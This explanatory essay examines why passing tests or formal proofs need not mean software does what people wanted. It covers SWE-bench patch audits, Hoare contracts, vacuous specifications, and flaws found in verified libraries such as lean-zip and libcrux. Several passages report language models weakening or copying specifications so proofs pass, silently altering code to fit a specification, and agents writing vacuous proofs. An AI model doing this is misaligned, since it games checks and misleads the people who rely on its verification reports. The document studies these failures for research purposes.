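SWE-bench's tests also let some wrong patches through. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed with their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the projects' tests on patches that had passed, and 7.2% to 8.4% failed, depending on the system that wrote them. According to Wu and colleagues, the same study used generated tests to compare the patches with the developers' fixes and found suspicious differences in 260 of 877. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct,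 but could not decide about the other 51. They often could not tell what the program should do, even with the bug report and the developers' fix.

Human reviewers can apply standards that tests don't check. In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. One of the four did not implement the core function correctly, and all four had inadequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that passing submissions would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

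In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the hidden tests. Many rejections concerned style or project standards, so that figure greatly overestimates the share of passing patches that behave wrongly. In other cases, the maintainers found that the patch broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

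METR also showed maintainers a few patches that the hidden tests had rejected. These covered 27 tasks, and METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model often failed. Maintainers might also have rejected some working patches because of their style, in which case METR would have missed some of the tests' mistakes.

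The agents in METR's studies had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after review. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

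## What a formal proof establishes about a program

All the checks described so far run a program on particular inputs. Formal verification covers every permitted input, but it needs a specification written in a language precise enough for a computer to reason about.

### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual form of these statements comes from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), which built on work by Robert Floyd. Hoare wrote `P {Q} R` to mean that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. P is the precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and R is the postcondition, which describes the result. Programmers often call the pair a contract.

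Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. In Python it looks like this:

```python
r = x
q = 0
while y <= r:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

To divide 17 by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times, which gives a quotient `q` of 3 and a remainder `r` of 2. A test would check one such case. Hoare proved that for all non-negative whole numbers `x` and `y`, if the program finishes dividing `x` by `y`, then `x = r + y × q` and `r` is smaller than `y`.

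The proof relies on the equation being true before and after every round of the loop. At the start it is true because r equals x and q is 0. Each round subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, and

`(r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q`

so if the equation was true before a round, it is still true afterwards. However many rounds there are, it will be true when the loop stops, and the loop stops only when r is smaller than y. Programmers now call a statement that every round preserves a loop invariant.

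Hoare described his result as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. It is insufficient for at least two reasons. If y is 0, the loop never ends, and `P {Q} R` guarantees nothing about a program that never finishes. The postcondition also doesn't require x and y to keep their original values, so a program that ignores its inputs and sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 would satisfy it.

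Some current tools also require a proof that the program finishes, including Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the contract and usually the loop invariants. Dafny turns these and the code into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. If the solver fails, the program may still be correct, because the solver may have missed a proof that exists.

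### Two contracts for the late fee

An agent that misread the library's request might write this contract for its function:

```
requires days >= 0
ensures is_member ==> result == min(2 * days, 20)
ensures !is_member ==> result == 0
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. `!` means "not" and `==>` means "implies". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so a line about members is true for any non-member.

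The function has two paths, and the proof takes them in turn.

- **The borrower is not a member.** The function returns 0. The line about members is automatically true, and the line about non-members requires 0.
- **The borrower is a member.** The function returns `min(2 * days, 20)`. The line about members requires exactly this, and the line about non-members is automatically true.

Every borrower is on one of these paths, so the proof succeeds for any number of days. If `days` were a 64-bit number, it would have about 9 quintillion permitted values for each kind of borrower, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. The proof needs only a few lines, but it proves that the function always charges the wrong people.

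The contract that matches the request has the two conditions the other way round:

```
requires days >= 0
ensures is_member ==> result == 0
ensures !is_member ==> result == min(2 * days, 20)
```

The proof now fails on both paths. The function returns 0 for non-members and `min(2 * days, 20)` for members, and the contract requires the reverse. On either path, the verifier would have to show that `min(2 * days, 20)` is 0, which is true only if `days` is 0. A book that is one day late is a counterexample in both cases.

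If the verifier is sound, the backwards function can pass only if the contract allows its behaviour. A proof covers all inputs, so no one has to generalise from a few, but someone still has to judge whether the contract matches what the library needed.

A language model has made this kind of mistake in both a specification and its program. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examines a collection of Dafny programs and specifications, many of them by GPT-4, in which each program provably met its specification. One task was to remove every element that has duplicates. GPT-4 took this to mean keeping one copy of each, and wrote a specification to match. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the intended result is 1, 3, 4, but GPT-4's reading gives 1, 2, 3, 4 (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*). Reviewers of the collection caught the mistake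 by comparing the specification with the task.

### A specification taken from the code

The agent's contract describes exactly what its function does, which makes it the function's strongest postcondition. One condition is stronger than another if it implies the other but not the reverse. For example, "the fee is 6" is stronger than "the fee is at most 20". *Gradual Exact Logic* defines the strongest postcondition `sp(P, C)` as the strongest condition that must hold after the program C runs from a state satisfying P. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) also gives a rule for code that branches:

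`sp(P, if E then C1 else C2) = sp(P ∧ E, C1) ∨ sp(P ∧ ¬E, C2)`

Here `∧` means "and", `∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not". For the late-fee function, the rule gives

`(days ≥ 0 ∧ ¬is_member ∧ result = 0) ∨ (days ≥ 0 ∧ is_member ∧ result = min(2 × days, 20))`

which is the agent's contract in different notation.

If we ignore termination, a program C satisfies a contract with precondition P and postcondition R exactly when its strongest postcondition, `sp(P, C)`, implies R. If R is `sp(P, C)` itself, the verifier only has to show that a statement implies itself. So every program satisfies an exact description of what it does, however wrong that behaviour is. By Hoare's rule of consequence, it also satisfies every statement that follows from that description. A specification correctly derived from the code therefore cannot expose a fault in the code.

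Specifications derived from code are useful, as are tests that record a program's current output. *Inferring Concise Specifications of APIs* (2019) presents Strongarm, a tool that derives postconditions from Java code, and the tool in *CISE3* (2020) generates a postcondition as a hint for the programmer. A derived contract can also help a reviewer. A librarian who read that members pay 2 per day would object at once, but would have found the fault by reading the contract, without any help from the proof.

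A language model that can see the code may write this kind of specification even when it also has the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that counts the cells in a diamond shape of size n by returning `2n(n − 1) + 1`. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and the verifier proved it immediately. A wrong formula copied the same way would also have passed. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it defined each diamond's cell count as that of the next smaller diamond plus `4(n − 1)`. This was closer to the task's wording, but the verifier could not complete the proof, even though the code was correct.

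The researchers then gave three models the task descriptions and code for 903 wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They did not tell the models that the code was wrong. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts (7%), the model wrote a specification that the wrong program provably met. Judging by test cases, 111 of these specifications followed the program's wrong behaviour, and 74 were too weak to rule it out.

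The 7% is low partly because most proof attempts failed, whether or not the program was correct. With the same kind of prompt, only 277 of 1,500 attempts on correct programs (18%) ended in a proof. A successful proof was still useful evidence. If 80% of programs are correct, these rates imply that about 92% of those with a proof are correct. But more than four in five correct programs would get no proof. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning mode, so a model that reasons first might do better. But contest problems describe their requirements more precisely than most requests do.

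Revising a specification until the proof succeeds could push it to match faulty code, as revising a test until it passes can. Wang and colleagues therefore let their revision loop stop after a failed proof if a language model judged that the specification matched the requirement. On the wrong programs, this loop increased the number of faithful specifications from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek. The number fell from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5.

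### Incomplete specifications

A specification can allow wrong behaviour without mentioning it. Suppose a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is in order. The table shows how adding requirements affects the result for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that satisfies them |
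|---|---|
| ascending order | an empty list |
| ascending order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| ascending order, same length, same distinct values | 1, 1, 3 |
| ascending order, each value as often as in the input | none, since only 1, 3, 3 is left |

Reviewers can miss such gaps. In the collection that Lahiri examined, reviewers had given their highest rating to a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists but did not require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list satisfied it.

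In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) propose a test for gaps like these. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, their tool generates a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to prove that the two results are equal from the function's contract alone, without looking at its code. To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that meets the specification but gives a different answer.

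One function in their data calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the function with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

Of the 218 specifications that human reviewers had labelled, 51 were weak, and the reviewers had labelled 19 of those as strong. A weak specification is not always a mistake, because some tasks have several acceptable answers. For example, the shared elements 4 and 5 could come in either order. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a strong specification can still be wrong. The agent's late-fee contract is strong, since it allows exactly one fee for each borrower and number of days.

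Some programs pass verification without any postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) followed an existing method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (`ensures` line). For these programs, Dafny still checked some properties, such as whether they finish, but proved nothing general about their answers. The researchers blame the use of "verified" as a single score, because the method's example prompt contains no postcondition.

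One system requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust, but a specification that is wrong or too weak could also cause a verified program to fail.

Specifications that miss part of the requirement seem to be more common than empty ones. *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models to write verified Dafny code, analysed 115 failures. In 60, the specification was weaker than the reference version, and in only four was it trivial, such as `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. But a partial specification can still omit most of the requirement. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, that constrains only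 the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass.

### Vacuous proofs

A vacuous proof is a valid proof of a statement that puts no real constraint on the program. One cause is a contradictory precondition. Suppose one programmer adds `requires days >= 1` to the late-fee contract, thinking of overdue books, and another adds `requires days < 1`, thinking of books returned on time. No number satisfies both, so the contract covers no inputs and any program meets it, including one that returns a fee of 1,000,000 for every input.

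Silva and colleagues check for contradictory assumptions by adding the line `assert false` after the calls in their small test program. This assertion is never true, so if Dafny proves it, the assumptions must contradict each other. If Dafny fails to prove it, there may still be a contradiction that the solver missed. Verifying the code that calls the function may also expose a contradiction, because each call must meet the precondition and none can. Calls from outside the verified code won't expose it this way, because Dafny doesn't check them.

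A precondition can also be consistent but too narrow. With `requires days == 0`, the fee is 0 for everyone, so the backwards function satisfies even the contract that matches the library's request. The proof would be correct but cover only the books for which the mistake makes no difference.

In other vacuous proofs, the conclusion repeats the assumption. Agents told to use Verus in the Zstandard experiment often wrote such proofs. One assumed that three numbers a, b and c were each greater than 0 and no larger than a fourth number, `window`, and concluded the same about c, a and b. Apart from the changed order, the statement has the form "if A, then A", which is true whatever the program does.

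### Proofs about a different program

A proof can also be about something other than the code people will run. Dafny can't check the library's Python function directly, so an agent might first translate it into Dafny. If the agent followed the library's request and wrote the condition correctly in the translation, Dafny would prove the translation correct against the right contract, but the Python function would still charge members.

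A model can also change the program while adding a specification. According to *Spec-Harness* (2026), existing methods that ask a model to specify a Java function do not check whether it has silently altered the code to fit the specification. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers compared each function before and after a model worked on it, looking for changed code and weakened contracts. Either could mean that the model had proved something easier than the original task.

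Even a faithful translation may use idealised arithmetic. Whole numbers in Dafny can be any size, but an ordinary whole number in Java has 32 bits and wraps around to negative values when it gets too large. In a Java version of the late-fee function, a member who was 1,073,741,824 days late would owe −2,147,483,648. A library would never reach that number of days, which is nearly three million years, but the difference could matter in a program that handles large numbers. The opposite mismatch led to the needless overflow safeguard in the Zstandard experiment.

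The agents in that experiment mostly proved things about separate models or about general arithmetic. Some used solvers to prove properties of the formula for the number of sequences, then wrote `|` instead of `+` in their Rust code. Agents told to use Kani, which checks Rust code directly, occasionally applied it to their actual program. In one of 160 runs, Kani found a substantial bug, which the agent then fixed. That is a poor rate, but a proof about a separate model cannot find a mistake that exists only in the Rust code.

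### Properties that need little knowledge of the intent

Some properties are desirable in almost any program, so stating them doesn't require knowing what a particular customer wanted. One is memory safety, which means the program never reads or writes memory outside the areas it may use. Another is that the program never crashes, for instance by dividing by zero. Proofs of such properties are valuable because violations may appear only on rare inputs, which a test suite can easily miss and an attacker may look for.

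Even these properties can depend a little on intent. If a function should raise an error to reject an invalid setting, a proof that it never raises one would prove that it behaves wrongly.

The late fee has a simple property of this kind, that it is always between 0 and 20. The contract needs only two lines:

```
requires days >= 0
ensures 0 <= result && result <= 20
```

Here `&&` means "and". On one path the function returns 0, which is within the limits. On the other it returns the smaller of `2 * days` and 20, which cannot exceed 20 and cannot be negative because `days` is at least 0. The same proof works for the correct function, which returns the same two expressions but for the opposite borrowers.

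The property rules out some mistakes. If the agent had written `max` instead of `min`, the fee after 11 days would be 22, which is above the upper limit. But a proof that the fee stays within its limits cannot show who is paying it.

| Property, for every `days` of at least 0 | Correct function | Backwards function |
|---|---|---|
| it always finishes without an error | holds | holds |
| the fee is between 0 and 20 | holds | holds |
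| for the same borrower, more days never mean a lower fee | holds | holds |
| members pay 0 | holds | fails |

Only the last property depends on knowing which borrowers the library wanted to exempt.

Equivalence with an earlier version takes its information about intent from existing code. The specification is that the old and new functions return the same result for every permitted input:

`old_fee(days, is_member) = new_fee(days, is_member)`

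When the task is to speed up a function people already rely on, equivalence with the old version may be nearly all the specification anyone needs. It is less useful when the task is to change the function's behaviour, since a correct change would break the equivalence. Requiring equivalence also preserves old faults. For example, a verifier could have proved that the agent's rewrite of the cap calculation agrees with the original for every borrower, including on members' charges.

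## Faults found in software that had been proved correct

Software with a valid proof can still be faulty for three reasons. The specification may require the wrong behaviour, the proof may not cover the faulty code, or the fault may be in the trusted base (the compiler, runtime, hardware model and proof checker that the proof assumes are correct). Only a wrong specification repeats the library agent's mistake, in which a program is proved correct but does the wrong thing. In most of the documented cases, the fault was outside what the proof covered.

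Software can be called "formally verified" when only some of its properties have been proved. The maintainers of mlkem-native, a library for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers), publish a document on the limits of their proofs. They have proved that the assembly routines for two common processor families compute the right results. For the C code, they have proved mainly memory safety and the absence of overflows, and they rely on tests to show that it follows the standard. Proofs can also miss faults they are meant to rule out. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, reports that the project's verification approach failed to catch certain integer overflows.

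### A compression library built and proved by agents

In early 2026, ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. According to one of its main theorems, anyone who compresses less than a gigabyte of data, at any compression level, and decompresses the result gets the original data back. In May, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the language's chief architect, presented this theorem as proof that the code is correct. By June, the version of the theorem on the language's website (Lean, 2026) had a maximum output size chosen by the caller instead of the one-gigabyte limit.

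The theorem alone does not show that lean-zip uses the standard format. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas a decompressor receives many files from elsewhere, some of them damaged or malicious.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, lists further proofs about the library, covering DEFLATE (the compression method that zlib uses), Huffman codes (which give common symbols shorter codes) and CRC32 (a checksum). These proofs make it less likely that the library uses a private format, provided their definitions match the published standard. The converted library also passed a test suite, which is separate evidence that it behaves like zlib.

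In April, kirancodes gave Claude a copy of lean-zip without its theorems or documentation, so that Claude would not give up early because it knew the code had been proved correct. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In roughly 105.8 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code but found two faults outside it.

One fault was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files and had no theorems about it. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the compressed data that follows, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program.

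The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting C++ code that compiled Lean programs use. To store `n` bytes, the runtime reserves `24 + n`, and it calculates the sum as a 64-bit number. If `n` is the largest such number, the sum wraps around:

`24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23`, which the runtime stores as 23

The runtime then tries to read up to `2^64 − 1` bytes into a space of 23 bytes, and can overwrite adjacent memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. It did not undermine the proofs, because a separate component, the kernel, checks them, and Lean's website lists several independent kernels.

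A malicious file can trigger both faults through the same size value, which the parser doesn't check. Comparing the claimed size with the real one would have protected lean-zip from both, though other Lean programs would still have used the faulty runtime. It was also easy to misjudge what the proofs covered. kirancodes describes the stripped copy, including its parser, as purely verified code, and only later explains that nobody had proved anything about the parser.

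The absence of memory faults in 105.8 million runs is weaker evidence for the theorems than it sounds, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in unproved code. The unproved parser, also written in Lean, had no memory corruption of its own. The fuzzers were also looking for crashes and memory errors, so they would not have detected a program that ran safely but wrote files in the wrong format.

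### Compilers and distributed systems

An older study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), tested whether proved code gives the right answers. The researchers built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults to compiler developers.

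One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves like its source code. The researchers found faults in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not then cover, and some of these silently produced wrong programs. They found none in its proved optimisation passes, although every other compiler they tested had faults in its optimisation passes. They tested the newest version of CompCert for about six years of processor time, and it never produced a wrong program.

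CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor also contained a mistake. The model set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so the proof allowed instructions that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected them.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Code review and testing found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the proved protocols, which are the hardest part of such a system to get right.

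Both studies are good evidence that proof prevents faults, because the researchers searched the proved and unproved parts with the same methods and found almost all the faults in the unproved parts. But three of the 16 faults in the distributed systems were in specifications, and testing a compiler with random C programs cannot expose a mistake in its specification if everyone else misunderstands C in the same way.

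### A wrong constant in libcrux

In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software reported an error in the formal specification of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. The error concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key.

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To shorten its messages, it compresses these numbers to `d` bits each, and the receiver expands them again. The standard defines the expansion of a compressed value `y` as

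`Decompress_d(y) = round(3329 × y / 2^d)`

A computer can round to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor and then dividing and discarding the remainder. The divisor here is `2^d`, so the right amount to add is `2^(d−1)`. The specification in libcrux added 1,664 instead:

`(3329 × y + 1664) / 2^d`

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. That makes it correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but the specification used it for both operations.

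| `d` | `y` | Value in the standard | Value in the libcrux specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Symbolic Software states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of `d` it lists. This is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10. But when `d` is 11, the two added amounts differ by only 640, less than a third of the divisor, so the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

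The program's Rust code adds the correct amount, and only the specification was wrong. A proof that the code met this specification would have failed, but the build settings made the verifier accept that proof without checking it. So no completed proof ever approved a wrong program because of this error.

Code that did follow the specification would probably have failed its first realistic test. It would have expanded a message bit of 0 to 832, and the standard's compression converts 832 to 0 but 833 to 1. ML-KEM adds random noise to its values, so the receiver would often have decoded the 0 as a 1.

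Symbolic Software found two more errors of this kind. The encryption specification left out a step that converts a polynomial back to its ordinary form before others are added to it, although the Rust code included the step. The other error was a lemma (a smaller statement used in a larger proof) that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The default build skipped checking this lemma because the check was slow, but Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

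### What Cryspen said

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote the ML-KEM specification file. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) stated on 12 February that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He was responding to earlier reports of other faults. His statement does not address the specification errors, which Symbolic Software published afterwards in reply. He acknowledged that much of libcrux is unproved, and wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

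The two sides were in open dispute. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had blocked its account, closed its proposed corrections and later merged copies of them. A libcrux security advisory reproduced by GCVE (2026) credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software with first reporting two of the earlier faults. The dispute hardly affects the evidence for the decompression error, because anyone can check the arithmetic. Symbolic Software's proposed correction changes one term, from `1664` to `pow2 (d - 1)`.

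All three errors count as bugs "in the verified code", and so contradict Bhargavan, if the phrase includes the specifications and proofs, but not if it means only the code that runs. Someone deciding whether to trust the library would also want to know whether the automated build runs the proofs, and the criticism of Cryspen on this point seems fair.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 faults in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. The faults that could harm users were in the unproved code. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) describes an unproved fallback routine that corrupted calculations on some Arm processors, producing wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Kobeissi reports that another fault, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

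Another of the nine disabled a security check in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) explains that, at one of the three security levels, the code was supposed to reject any signature containing a number of 130,994 or more. Someone had doubled a constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The numbers can never exceed 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. Cryspen corrected the code in March.

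The fourth specification error was in a description of a processor's multiplication instruction, which defined the product of `x` and `y` as `x` times `x`. The description is part of the trusted base because it describes the hardware, not what users want. According to Symbolic Software, the faulty definition is hidden from the solver, which uses separate assumptions that describe multiplication correctly. Proofs from those assumptions could still be right about the real instruction, so Symbolic Software's conclusion that the proofs would accept incorrect code seems too strong. However, a later proof might use the hidden definition as well as the assumptions. The two contradict each other, and a solver can prove anything from a contradiction.

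Later tests found no sign that the specification errors had affected the running code. Symbolic Software (2026) wrote 129 tests aimed at the kinds of faults it had found in audits, including the missing conversion step, and libcrux passed. In a separate comparison, bshastry found that libcrux, mlkem-native and a third implementation produced identical bytes from the same inputs.

In a conference presentation, Bhargavan reports that the effort to prove libcrux correct had also revealed a fault in several widely used implementations of Kyber, the scheme on which ML-KEM is based. These implementations divided secret numbers, which Cryspen's method forbids. The time a processor takes to divide can depend on the numbers, so an attacker who measures it may learn something about a secret. Researchers named the vulnerability KyberSlash.

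### Proofs against the wrong requirement

The clearest example of wrong code with a valid proof comes from HACL\*, an older library that Bhargavan helped to create and that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and "had to change the code and proofs". The code was therefore wrong even though it had been proved to meet its specification. He gives no details of the two mistakes, so their seriousness is unclear. Faults in the library's 1,800 lines of unproved supporting code were more common.

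Other proofs leave out something that people wanted. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes one in a 2026 report on its own verification work. Monad accepts transactions before it has finished carrying out earlier ones, so it has to use a balance that is three blocks out of date to judge whether a sender can pay the fee. To make this safe, the design reserves 10 units of the currency in each account for fees. The company proved fee solvency, which means that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay the fee when the transaction's turn comes.

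An internal review later found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. Fee solvency does not rule this out, since even a system that cancelled every payment would satisfy it. Category Labs writes that it could have avoided the problem by also proving that the system cancels a transaction only when a later one might otherwise be unable to pay. Nobody had thought to require this, so the specification was incomplete in the same way as a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

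In the same project, the engineers found a mistake in the first design while trying to prove fee solvency, before anyone had written the code. The design checked only the sender's balance after each transaction. But a transaction from Bob can trigger a program that spends all of Alice's money, and Monad may already have accepted a transaction from Alice. When the engineers gave the old design document to Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, it found a different mistake but missed this one.

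The proof was about a model of the design, and the C++ code later differed from that model. On a test network, one computer crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee. Claude missed this fault in repeated reviews of the code, but found it after the engineers gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a counterexample. This suggests that a precise specification can be useful even before anyone attempts a proof.

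*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2024) describes a systematic search for incomplete specifications, using a form of mutation testing. If an altered version of a proved program still meets the specification, the project's tests help to show whether the developers meant to allow the change. The method helped to confirm 13 blind spots in one open-source project's specification and 21 in another's. Like DafnyCert, it cannot find a requirement that is precise but wrong.

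### Specifications written by models

People wrote most of the specifications in these cases. When a language model writes them, the chance of a mistake depends heavily on the task and on how strictly researchers judge the result. Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, tests whether a model can write the code, the specification and the proof. In its published results, the best general-purpose model's first attempt at a specification accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong ones in about half of the tasks. The model completed fewer than 5% of the proofs.

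CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems from the same year, is stricter. The model must write a specification that is provably equivalent to one it has not seen, then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. The best result was one problem completed from start to finish.

Those proof rates are badly out of date, since agents have now proved whole libraries. Progress on specifications is harder to judge from finished projects. An agent can keep revising a proof until the checker accepts it, but the checker doesn't test whether the specification matches what people wanted. In the more recent experiment with wrong contest programs, models rarely wrote a specification that the program was proved to meet, partly because so many proofs failed. Better provers would complete more of those proofs without improving the specifications, so more wrong programs would be approved.

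*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system in which agents study an existing codebase, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human involvement. On three projects it produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, which would include any vacuous ones.

Every proof in Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library announced in November, depends on model-written specifications. Models wrote the assembly code for six processor families, the proofs, the specifications of the algorithms and the descriptions of the processors. Lean checks the assembly and the proofs, so the developers do not review them, but people review all the specifications by hand.

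An error like the one in libcrux would have a different effect in such a library. If a specification contained 1,664 in place of `2^(d−1)` and the reviewers missed it, the models would write fast assembly code that expanded 0 to 832, and the proof would succeed. Someone would probably discover the mistake when the library was first used to agree on a key with another program.

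## Whether any check can reach intent

The backwards late-fee function passed its tests and also had a valid proof. Both results are instances of a general argument that computer scientists and philosophers have debated since the 1970s. It has three premises:

1. An automatic check compares a program with an explicit statement, such as an expected value or a specification.
2. Someone has to produce that statement by interpreting what people want.
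3. The misreading that spoiled the program can also spoil the statement.

It follows that passing a check does not by itself establish that a program does what people wanted.

A second library could have the opposite rule, charging members but not visitors because it has no way to bill visitors. The agent's function would be right for this library but is wrong for the first one. The function, the tests and the contract would be the same for both, so a tool that works only from those must give both libraries the same result, and a pass cannot show which library the function suits.

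The second premise does not hold when a tool derives the statement from the code, as many test generators do, because nobody then interprets the request. The conclusion still holds, since the statement contains no information about the request beyond what is already in the code.

The third premise is only that a misreading can spoil both the program and the statement. It doesn't include a probability, which may be low for a clear request. The argument also doesn't make tests and proofs equally weak, because a test suite can mislead by trying too few inputs and a proof cannot. A pass can still be good evidence if right programs pass much more often than wrong ones.

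### From an informal wish to a formal statement

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave an early version of the second premise in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that because requirements are informal and programs are formal, someone has to get from one to the other, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". They thought this self-evident and were dismayed that some colleagues disputed it.

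It was a side point in their paper. They mainly argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, explaining it to each other, finding new versions and using the result elsewhere. They expected a program's verification to persuade nobody, because it could run to dozens of tedious pages that nobody would read.

The paper drew a page of praise and some detailed criticism, printed together as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, wrote the longest reply, answering the paper quotation by quotation. But he agreed about the informal step: "we have no way of proving what users want". He distinguished program correctness (the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (the specification is what the users wanted), and thought that specification mistakes were usually more common.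 He expected faults in verified programs to resemble a work-to-rule, in which staff obey every instruction to the letter. For example, a program might send a cheque for $0.00 because no one had specified otherwise.

The letter writers drew different conclusions from this. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, argued that a verifier could show only that two encodings of a specification do the same thing, and would therefore end up as a historical curiosity. Leslie Lamport compared a program without a demonstration of its correctness to a mathematical conjecture. Maurer held that the formal and informal steps are both necessary and that neither is valid without the other. Maurer's position seems the best of the three, because comparing two encodings can expose a mistake in either one, even if it cannot show that they match what users want.

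Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson later showed more exactly where the informal steps occur, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate the machine that programmers build from its environment, the part of the world that the project is about. In their definitions, reproduced in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is, with or without the machine. A specification also describes something desired, but programmers can implement it directly.

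With *R* for the requirements, *K* for the domain knowledge and *S* for the specification, the aim is to prove

`K, S ⊢ R`

which means that *R* follows from *K* and *S* together. The library's rule might look like this:

| Part | In the library |
|---|---|
| Requirement *R* | Members never pay a late fee. |
| Domain knowledge *K* | The computer's record of who is a member is up to date, and the desk charges whatever the function returns. |
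| Specification *S* | The function returns 0 for anyone whom the record lists as a member. |

The proof starts with any member who has an overdue book. By *K*, the record lists this person as a member. By *S*, the function returns 0, and by *K* again, the desk charges 0.

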